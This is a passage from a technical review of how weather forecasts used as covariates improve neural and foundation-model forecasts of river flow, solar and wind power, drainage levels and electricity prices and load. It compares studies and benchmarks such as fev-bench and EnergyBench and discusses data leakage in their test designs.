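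Using more sources of rainfall data may also help. On 1,218 shared gauges, Google's global flood model had a median KGE of 0.678, compared with 0.636 for AIFL. Google's model combines two ECMWF products with rain gauge and satellite data, and these sources have different errors. It also did poorly at only 44 of the 125 gauges where AIFL had a KGE below zero. But the two models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rain inputs.

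### European rivers without the weather forecast

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* comes closer to measuring the value of a weather forecast within one model. Its network divides Europe into cells of one arcminute (less than 2 kilometres) and passes information from each cell to the next one downstream. Its inputs are the last few days of weather from four sources and a high-resolution IFS forecast for the period ahead. The researchers removed one input at a time and forecast river flow four days ahead at gauges in central Europe in 2022 and 2023. The table also gives the F1 score for floods of a size expected every 1.5 to 20 years.

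| Input removed | KGE | F1 for floods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.311 |
| Satellite rain | 0.749 | 0.286 |
| Rain gauges | 0.731 | 0.307 |
| Current state from the weather model | 0.716 | 0.213 |
| Fixed attributes of the land | 0.716 | 0.269 |
| Weather station grid | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| Weather forecast | 0.565 | 0.101 |

Removing the weather forecast lowered KGE by 0.18, while no other removal lowered it by more than 0.04. Part of this gap comes from the test design, because the four sources of past weather overlap and can fill in for one another, but nothing replaces the only source of future weather. Removing all four past sources at once would be a fairer comparison.

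Without the forecast, the model kept three quarters of its KGE but only a third of its flood score. Ordinary flows over four days depend largely on water already in the basin, but most floods need new rain.

Unlike the test with one-day rain in AIFL, this one has the inputs an operator would have. Every forecast uses the weather forecast issued at its origin, so the rain for day 4 has the errors of a four-day forecast. The training data match these conditions less well, because IFS forecasts were available only from 2007 and the researchers filled the first 15 of 30 pretraining years with ERA5-Land. In those years, the weather input for day 10 contained almost no error, so the network may have learned to give too much weight to rain forecast many days ahead.

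### Solar plants

Today's solar output gives little information about tomorrow's clouds, so weather forecasts should help predict solar power. In *Forecasting Intraday Power Output by a Set of PV Systems*, Bruneau, Fiorelli and colleagues (2023) trained a single DeepAR model on hourly data from 119 solar installations in Luxembourg, covering 2020 and 2021. The model uses the previous 48 hours of output to forecast the 24 hours from midnight.

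A physical model converted ECMWF forecasts of sunlight into the power that each installation should produce, and DeepAR received this estimate as a future covariate instead of the weather forecasts. Each hour has three estimates, based on forecasts issued on the same day, the day before and two days before. The table gives the mean absolute error in daylight hours as a percentage of each installation's capacity, along with the CRPS.

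| Forecast | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR with the physical forecasts | 6.71% | 4.82 |
| Physical model alone | 7.96% | – |
| DeepAR without the physical forecasts | 9.33% | 6.58 |
| Previous day's output | 10.12% | – |

The weather-based covariates lowered DeepAR's MAE by 28% and its CRPS by 27%, enough to beat the physical model by 16%. Without them, DeepAR was worse than the physical model and slightly worse than a simple method that resamples past values (9.04%).

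Past output helped because it allowed DeepAR to correct the physical forecasts. These forecasts were consistently off for one installation whose technical description doesn't mention that its roof has two slopes, and DeepAR learned to correct for the error. DeepAR beat the physical model at 118 of the 119 installations. At the remaining one, it missed a sudden peak that the physical model had predicted.

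DeepAR also trained on archived weather forecasts here, as in model output statistics, so the standard deviation it learned should account for the errors in those forecasts. But Bruneau and colleagues don't report interval coverage, so it's unclear how well calibrated the intervals are. They don't discuss the CRPS in detail because it was almost perfectly correlated with the MAE across their models.

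The 13,498 test samples amount to only about 150 different days of weather, because all the installations lie within an area of 4 by 4 kilometres and their outputs on a given day had a median correlation of 0.95. The researchers drew these days from the same two years as the training days, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict a new year.

Forecasting 24 hours ahead is easier than forecasting further ahead. Shang and colleagues describe an industrial solar plant where LightGTS-Cov forecasts the output of 23 inverters (the devices that convert a panel's current for the grid). It predicts the next 15 days in five-minute steps, or 4,320 values per inverter. The past covariates are readings from sensors at the plant. The future covariates are forecasts of total sunlight, direct sunlight, air temperature and humidity for all 15 days.

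LightGTS-Cov had much lower errors than the same model without covariates, and lower errors than Chronos-2, which has about 100 times as many weights. The comparison adds the sensor data and the weather forecasts at the same time and averages the errors over all 15 days, so the gain could come mostly from the first week, or partly from the sensors. Splitting the errors by lead time would show when the weather forecasts stop helping.

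### A rain forecast that was the recorded rain

Some studies call their future weather inputs forecasts when the inputs are observations. *AquaCast* (Abdollahinejad, Baghersalimi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts water levels and flows at four points in the drainage system of Lausanne, Switzerland, a steep city where rain reaches the pipes very quickly. The data cover 517 days in 15-minute steps, with rainfall from one weather station.

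The researchers trained their network with no rain data, with the past day's rain, and with both past and future rain. They took the future rain from the same station's record and call it a "perfect forecast", although they introduce it as a forecast report. The table gives the average squared error over the four points, on a scale where 1 is the variance of the training data.

| Horizon | No rain | Past rain | Past and future rain |
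|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.483 | 0.441 | 0.181 |
| 2 days | 0.526 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| 5 days | 0.567 | 0.570 | 0.201 |
| 7.5 days | 0.601 | 0.585 | 0.222 |

Past rain lowered the error by 9% over one day and by 3% over 7.5 days, while future rain lowered it by more than 60% at every horizon. This is about what the response-delay formula predicts for a fast system, in which the rain of one day has little effect on the next. (The paper's table gives identical errors for two of the four points, which must be a copying mistake. The averages do not match the duplicated values, so they probably come from the correct ones.)

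The errors in the last column barely change with the horizon, which is typical of perfect foresight. Real forecasts of hourly rain at one station are much less accurate a week ahead than a day ahead, so the drainage forecasts would also get worse at longer horizons. Abdollahinejad and colleagues argue that rain forecasts in Switzerland are precise enough to use, but they did not test any. Because the network learned from recorded rain, its errors with rain forecasts made a week ahead could exceed those in the column for past rain.

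### Many weather scenarios or one

Running a neural network on a weather ensemble, a set of weather scenarios, goes back at least to Taylor and Buizza's *Neural Network Load Forecasting with Weather Ensemble Predictions* (2002). They ran a neural model of electricity demand on each scenario, for lead times of one to ten days. The average of the resulting demand forecasts was more accurate than a forecast from the usual single weather prediction. One reason is that demand responds nonlinearly to temperature, so a model given only the average weather gets the average demand wrong, as in the earlier example of the stream that rises only after heavy rain. The spread of the scenarios also gave uncertainty estimates that compared well with those from past forecast errors alone.

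Ensembles are now standard in physical river forecasting, including in the European and global flood systems at ECMWF. The Swiss groundwater study by Collenteur and colleagues also used an ensemble. AIFL uses only the control forecast, a single run of the weather model.

A network can also produce its own ensemble from a single weather forecast. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, the network receives 32 random numbers along with the weather, and a different draw gives a different forecast of the rivers. The researchers trained it on a form of the CRPS for a small number $M$ of forecasts:

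$$\frac1M\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m,m'}|x_m-x_{m'}|.$$

The first term is the average error of the forecasts $x_m$, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. Suppose four forecasts of a river's flow are 10, 12, 13 and 17 cubic metres per second and the actual flow is 14. The average error is 2.5 and the spread term is 1.83, so the score is 0.67. Four identical forecasts of 13 would have a smaller average error, 1, but no spread, so their score would be worse, at 1. Training on this score therefore teaches the network to produce forecasts that differ from one another by about as much as they err.

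Each ensemble member uses the same random numbers at every place and lead time, so one member can stay wetter than the others along a whole river and for several days. With 12 members and a forecast period in 2024 and 2025, the network had a CRPS of 1.76, compared with 2.20 for the best of three other neural networks. The flows in this comparison are simulated values from a reanalysis of European rivers.

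Combining the two approaches counts the weather error twice, because a network trained on past forecasts already includes that error in its spread. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 9, a model trained on weather forecasts with an error variance of 40 learns a slope of 0.36 and a total error variance of 16.1. If a user runs this model on 50 scenarios that spread around the forecast with a variance of 40 and pools the results, the variance rises to 21.2 and the 90% intervals cover about 94% of outcomes.

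Weather scenarios therefore suit a network trained on recorded weather, whose spread contains only the noise of the river or the demand itself. A network trained on archived forecasts needs only one forecast, preferably of the same kind and lead time as in training. AIFL falls between the two because its second training stage used only one-day forecasts. On day 10, its typical training error would understate the weather error, while running it on an ensemble would count the one-day part of that error twice.

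## Benchmarks of foundation models with and without covariates

The studies in the earlier sections each tested a few models on one kind of target, often in a single region or season. A benchmark runs many models on many tasks under the same rules, so one unusual river or wet autumn can't determine the result. But the average over all tasks is harder to apply to any particular task, because covariates may help a lot on some and not at all on others.

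### The gain from covariates in fev-bench

In fev-bench, 46 of the 100 tasks include covariates, and four of those have only static ones. On the other 42, Shchur and colleagues ran two pretrained models with and without the covariates. Chronos-2 received past and future covariates. TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tabular data to time series, received only the future ones. The table gives their skill scores for quantile forecasts.

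| Model | Without covariates | With covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |

A skill score of 40.9% means that Chronos-2's error without covariates averaged 59.1% of the error of the baseline, which repeats the last season. Covariates lowered this to 53.0%, a relative reduction of about 10%.

This average is a geometric mean over the tasks, and very different patterns can produce it. The error may have fallen by 10% on every task, or it may have halved on seven tasks and stayed the same on the other 35, because $0.5^{7/42}$ is 0.89. Shchur and colleagues report only the average, so a hydrologist can't tell which is closer to the truth.

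Twelve of the 42 tasks have only past covariates, which TabPFN-TS did not receive, so its inputs on those tasks were the same in both runs. Its whole gain must therefore come from the other 30 tasks, where its error must have fallen by about 17%.

A large collection also makes it possible to check whether a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the collection, allowing repeats, and compare the models on them. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains 95% of the results. Chronos-2 stayed ahead of every other model in this test. They report no such range for the gain from covariates. That range would probably be too narrow, since some tasks are closely related. For example, three of the electricity load tasks use the same six series at intervals of 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

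Forecasting several related targets together helped much less than covariates did. On the 35 tasks with more than one target, joint modelling raised Chronos-2's skill score from 54.4% to 55.0%, which is about 1% less error. Toto, a foundation model from Datadog, improved by the same amount. A joint forecast uses the other series only up to the forecast origin, so they work like past covariates. The small gain suggests that most of the benefit in the 42 covariate tasks comes from covariate values after the origin. This evidence is weak because the two sets of tasks differ, and about half of the 35 concern cloud computing systems.

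The benchmark also includes DeepAR, trained separately on each task. Its skill score over all 100 tasks was 29.1%, against 47.3% for Chronos-2. But the baselines trained on each task did not use covariates, as Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) point out in *FETS Benchmark*. The gap therefore combines the effects of pretraining and covariates, and it does not show how much DeepAR would gain from weather inputs.

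### Observed weather among the future covariates

Thirty of the fev-bench tasks supply covariate values for the forecast period, but in only some of them could an operator have had these values in advance.

| Kind of task | Number | Future covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 15 | Typically holidays, prices and promotions |
| Electricity prices | 5 | Day-ahead forecasts |
| National electricity load | 3 | Weather from a reanalysis |
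| Load from forecasting competitions | 3 | One covariate, which the task list does not name |
| Solar power | 2 | Weather, with no sign that it is a forecast |
| Air quality | 2 | Measured weather |

Half of the tasks are in retail, where the covariates raise none of the difficulties of weather.

The three national load tasks assume perfect foresight. The copy of the data on Hugging Face includes temperature, two kinds of solar radiation, and actual wind and solar generation alongside the load. Shchur and colleagues took the weather data from Renewables.ninja, which, according to Open Power System Data's *Weather Data* (2020), computes its national averages from NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis. The longest task has a one-week horizon, so the model receives nearly perfect weather data for all seven days.

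The air quality tasks use sensor data from an Italian city, and the weather columns in Vito (2008), *Air quality*, are temperature, relative humidity and absolute humidity. One of the two tasks has a horizon of 28 days, far beyond the range of daily weather forecasts, so most of the gain from these inputs would not be available in practice.

For solar power, the Hugging Face listing has nine columns besides the output, and fev-bench supplies seven of them over the forecast horizon. One is day length, which anyone can calculate in advance. The others are weather variables such as cloud cover, rain and temperature, and none is labeled as a forecast.

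At least five of the 30 tasks therefore use observed weather, and the solar and competition tasks could bring the number to ten. If observed weather halved the error on seven tasks, that alone could account for the average gain of 10%. The documentation of the fev software is stricter than the benchmark, because AutoGluon's *Tasks & Benchmarks* gives weather data as an example of a covariate that is available only until the forecast starts.

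The three wind power tasks in fev-bench follow the stricter rule of supplying weather data only up to the forecast origin. Hugging Face lists these data as wind speed, wind direction and temperatures at each turbine. The horizons are two days and 14 days. A forecaster would normally have a wind forecast for at least the first week, so these tasks probably understate the value of weather inputs, whereas the load tasks overstate it.

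### Inputs published after the deadline

The five price tasks use real forecasts, but a real forecast can still be published too late to use. In Europe's day-ahead electricity market, traders submit bids by noon for every quarter-hour of the next day. EU rules require grid operators to publish their wind and solar forecasts for that day by 18:00, six hours after bidding closes. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) notes that several price-forecasting studies have nevertheless used these forecasts as inputs.

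The German price task may have the same problem. AutoGluon's *Forecast evaluation datasets* lists a forecast of wind and solar generation among the covariates but doesn't state when it was published. German operators now publish these forecasts at 18:00. If they also did so from 2012 to 2017, the period the data cover, the model had an input that traders didn't have when bidding.

A less obvious leak can come from the release times of weather forecasts. A weather model runs several times a day, and each run takes hours to compute and publish. Suppose a researcher tests a forecast for tomorrow, due at 11:30 this morning, using today's 12:00 UTC run from ECMWF. In summer, that run starts at 14:00 in Brussels and may not be available until about 21:00, but the error is easy to miss because the run carries today's date. The latest ECMWF run a trader could have used at 11:30 started at 00:00 UTC.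 The later run starts 12 hours closer to the weather it predicts and has smaller errors, so the test overstates the value of the covariate.

Measurements can leak too, because operators often revise the first published figures for generation and load, and archives usually keep only the revised ones. A test on archived data then gives the model a more accurate history than it would have had at the time.

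Another risk with foundation models is that their training data may have included a public test set. In fev-bench, developers must report any overlap, and Shchur and colleagues replace the scores on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model without covariates. The developers of Moirai-2.0 reported an overlap with 28% of the tasks. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS had no reported overlap, so if the reports are accurate, this problem should not affect the comparison with and without covariates.

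### EnergyBench's daily test

A live test removes these leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts. Genov and colleagues have run one every day since 2 October 2026. At 11:30, half an hour before bidding closes, they save one set of inputs and run every model on it. They don't score forecasts that finish after noon, and nobody can change a forecast later.

The models forecast the electricity price, wind power, solar power and load for the next day in 15-minute steps. The six zones are Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany with Luxembourg, and the two halves of Denmark. Danish load data were incomplete, which left 22 series. Every model receives the last 28 days of each series.

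The weather covariates come from three weather models, run by the German weather service, the US agency NOAA and ECMWF. Genov and colleagues use a run only if its starting time plus a fixed delay falls before 11:30. The delay is 3.5 hours for the German model and 7 hours for the other two, slightly longer than publication usually takes. They sample each forecast at 153 places, chosen according to where the wind farms, solar panels and people are. For each target, the foundation models receive three or four weather inputs, which are averages and measures of disagreement across the weather models. For prices, they also receive a load forecast, fuel costs and the expected wind and solar power in neighbouring zones.

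The weather inputs for the past 28 days also appear to be forecasts, chosen by the same rule for each day. If so, a foundation model infers the response to weather from forecasts with the same kind of error as tomorrow's forecast. Model output statistics uses the same principle, but the foundation model applies it within a single request and without retraining. This would explain part of the benefit compared with the perfect prog studies, where networks learned from exact weather and then received forecasts.

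The baseline repeats the value from the same quarter-hour one week earlier. Genov and colleagues add up each model's errors over all days, then divide by the baseline's total error. Averaging daily ratios instead can give a very different result. Suppose the baseline misses by 10 megawatts on a calm day and 200 on a windy one, while the model misses by 20 and 50. The daily ratios are 2 and 0.25, and their average of 1.13 makes the model look worse than the baseline. The ratio of the totals is 70/210, or 0.33.

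### Large gains for wind and solar, almost none for load

Ten foundation models ran both with and without covariates. The table gives the change in mean absolute error from adding covariates, for forecasts issued between 2 October and 2 November. Each comparison uses the same days and series for both versions of a model, but some cover only 18 days because the models joined late.

| Model | All targets | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
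|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | −51% | −33% | −73% | −61% | −1% |
| Chronos-2 | −48% | −34% | −67% | −57% | −4% |
| t0-gamma | −48% | −31% | −69% | −53% | −13% |
| t0-beta | −46% | −33% | −64% | −55% | −3% |
| Timestral | −46% | −21% | −72% | −53% | −3% |
| TiRex-2 | −45% | −24% | −69% | −53% | +4% |
| t0-alpha | −44% | −15% | −69% | −54% | −2% |
| Tabby (ridge) | −43% | −24% | −67% | −51% | 0% |
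| Tabby-Pretrain (ridge) | −43% | −25% | −67% | −48% | 0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (ridge) | −37% | −15% | −65% | −48% | +31% |

The first seven models take covariates directly. The last three forecast the residuals of a ridge regression on the covariates. The two Tabby models use no covariates for load.

Genov and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well each series' past predicts its future. Four weeks of wind power data contain almost no information about tomorrow's wind, and the same length of solar power data contains little about tomorrow's clouds. Load follows daily and weekly cycles that are visible in its past. Prices lie in between, because they have regular cycles but also fall when wind and sun are plentiful.

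Covariates improved Chronos-2's forecast of Belgian wind power on 8 October. Output stayed between 3.1 and 3.9 gigawatts until midday and fell to about 1.1 by the evening. Without covariates, Chronos-2 extended the recent low output and forecast less than 0.3 gigawatts for the whole day. With covariates, its forecast followed the expected weather but put the evening decline too late, as did the Belgian grid operator's forecast. The researchers picked a day on which covariates helped more than usual. In the median case for wind and solar, Chronos-2's error with covariates was 41% of its error without them.

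Results from two ridge regressions in the same benchmark, both trained on two years of data, support the explanation. One uses only past values of the target, and the other uses weather and the calendar, plus the previous day's price when it forecasts prices. The table gives their errors as a share of the baseline's.

| Inputs | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past values | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
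| Weather and calendar | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.51 |

Weather is far more useful than past values for forecasting wind. For load, however, the regression on weather and calendar variables is less accurate than repeating last week's values. This is partly because the regression is linear. A decision-tree model with similar inputs had an error of 0.69 for load.

The test month probably also contributed to the small effect on load. October in north-western Europe is mostly too warm for full heating and too cool for air conditioning, so temperature affects demand less than in January or July. When Kaljevic and colleagues tested zero-shot Chronos-2 on a whole year of Californian data, exact weather and generation inputs cut its error by 9%. Even in October, there was room for improvement in France, where the two best single models, Timestral and t0-gamma, had 41–59% more error on load than the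 operator's forecast, although they had slightly less in the other three zones. Electric heating is common in France, and four mild weeks would include few cold days from which a model could infer how demand responds.

Until 15 October, the load models also received the operators' load forecasts as a covariate. Genov and colleagues then removed this input because the models were also judged against it. The models had it for at most 10 of the 28 days of load forecasts in any zone, but part of Chronos-2's 4% gain on load may come from it rather than from the weather.

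### Covariates that made forecasts worse

TimesFM 2.5's load forecasts were 31% worse with covariates than without. Genov and colleagues attribute the loss to poor extrapolation, because the regression estimates the effect of weather from only 28 days of data. If the coldest of those days was 8 degrees and tomorrow will be 3, the regression has to extend its fitted line to a temperature outside the data. Any error this causes carries over into the final forecast, because the foundation model works on the residuals and never receives tomorrow's temperature.

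Models that take covariates directly can infer from the history that an input is unhelpful and give it little weight. TiRex-2's load error rose by 4%, the only increase among the seven. Covariates can still make other models worse, as they did with Moirai 2 in trial runs, and Genov and colleagues withdrew that version. They also withdrew the covariate version of Toto because it improved too little to justify its running time and memory use.

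Because of these withdrawals, the table leaves out one model that got worse and another that barely improved. All ten models that remain improved overall, so the gains of 37–51% describe models that use covariates well. A user who adds weather inputs to an arbitrary foundation model could gain much less, or lose accuracy.

The overall percentages also depend heavily on the mix of targets. The 22 series are six each for price, wind and solar, and four for load. If the effects on each target were the same but there were 16 load series and two each of the others, Chronos-2's overall gain would be 22% instead of 48%. The mix could explain much of the difference between EnergyBench's 48% and fev-bench's 10%, since fev-bench supplies future weather for only two solar power tasks and no wind tasks.

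### Trained models and grid operators

Weather inputs affected error much more than model size or design did. The foundation models had between 3 million and 331 million weights, and every version with covariates had a lower error than every version without them. Errors were 0.27–0.36 times the baseline's with covariates and 0.51–0.60 times without them.

A LightGBM model trained on the same covariates did about as well as the foundation models, which had no training on these series. With 28 days of data, its error was 0.34, slightly worse than most of the foundation models that take covariates directly. With two years of data, its error was 0.29, in the middle of their range. On wind, the two-year version had an error of 0.14 and beat every foundation model in the overall ranking. An operator with a long record from one wind farm may therefore not need a foundation model.

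Obermeier and colleagues found a clearer advantage for foundation models on 54 energy datasets. Genov and colleagues note that the study used archived ECMWF forecasts as future weather inputs. Chronos-2 with covariates had a median normalized error of 0.47, compared with 0.61 for XGBoost trained and tuned on each dataset. The datasets cover more kinds of target, including district heating and power grids, but the tests use past data, which may overlap with the foundation models' training data.

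On the series where grid operators publish a forecast before noon, the two best single foundation models still had 16–22% more error than the operators for wind and solar power, and 4–6% more for load, though the load gap is within the margin of error. On the same wind and solar series, the operators' final forecasts, which come out after the auction, had 14–17% less error than the best entry. These forecasts benefit from later weather runs and newer measurements, and perhaps from better information about the plants. A price model tested with them would have a much better input than any trader had at noon.

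### One October, one day ahead

EnergyBench covers 32 days in one autumn. The six zones are neighbours and often have the same weather, so the number of independent tests is closer to 32 than to the several hundred day-series pairs. Genov and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole days when they calculate uncertainty in the rankings. An effect of 64–73% on wind power is too large to be a quirk of one month, but the ranking of the models could easily be different in winter.

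Live testing also exposed faults in the input data. On six of the 32 days, the data provider delivered an incomplete run of the German weather model. In Denmark, a zero at the end of an unfinished load forecast caused the software to set demand to zero for the rest of the day. An operator would face similar problems, whereas archived data usually have the gaps filled.

The forecasts reach only about 12 to 36 hours ahead, when weather forecasts are most accurate, so the table does not show how much covariates would help on day 5 or day 10. Genov and colleagues also compare only the errors of point forecasts with and without covariates, although EnergyBench records quantile scores and the coverage of 80% intervals. It would be useful to know whether the intervals widen on days when the three weather models disagree, since the foundation models receive that disagreement as an input.

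Neither EnergyBench nor fev-bench includes river or well data. Storm drains respond to rain within minutes, so their recent flow, like a wind farm's recent output, is of little help in predicting tomorrow's. A slow aquifer is more like electricity load, because its past levels help predict much of its future, though it lacks load's regular daily cycle. These comparisons are rough, and a live test could check them. For the French wells, with their 93-day horizon, such a test would take three months to produce its first complete score and at least a year to cover every season.
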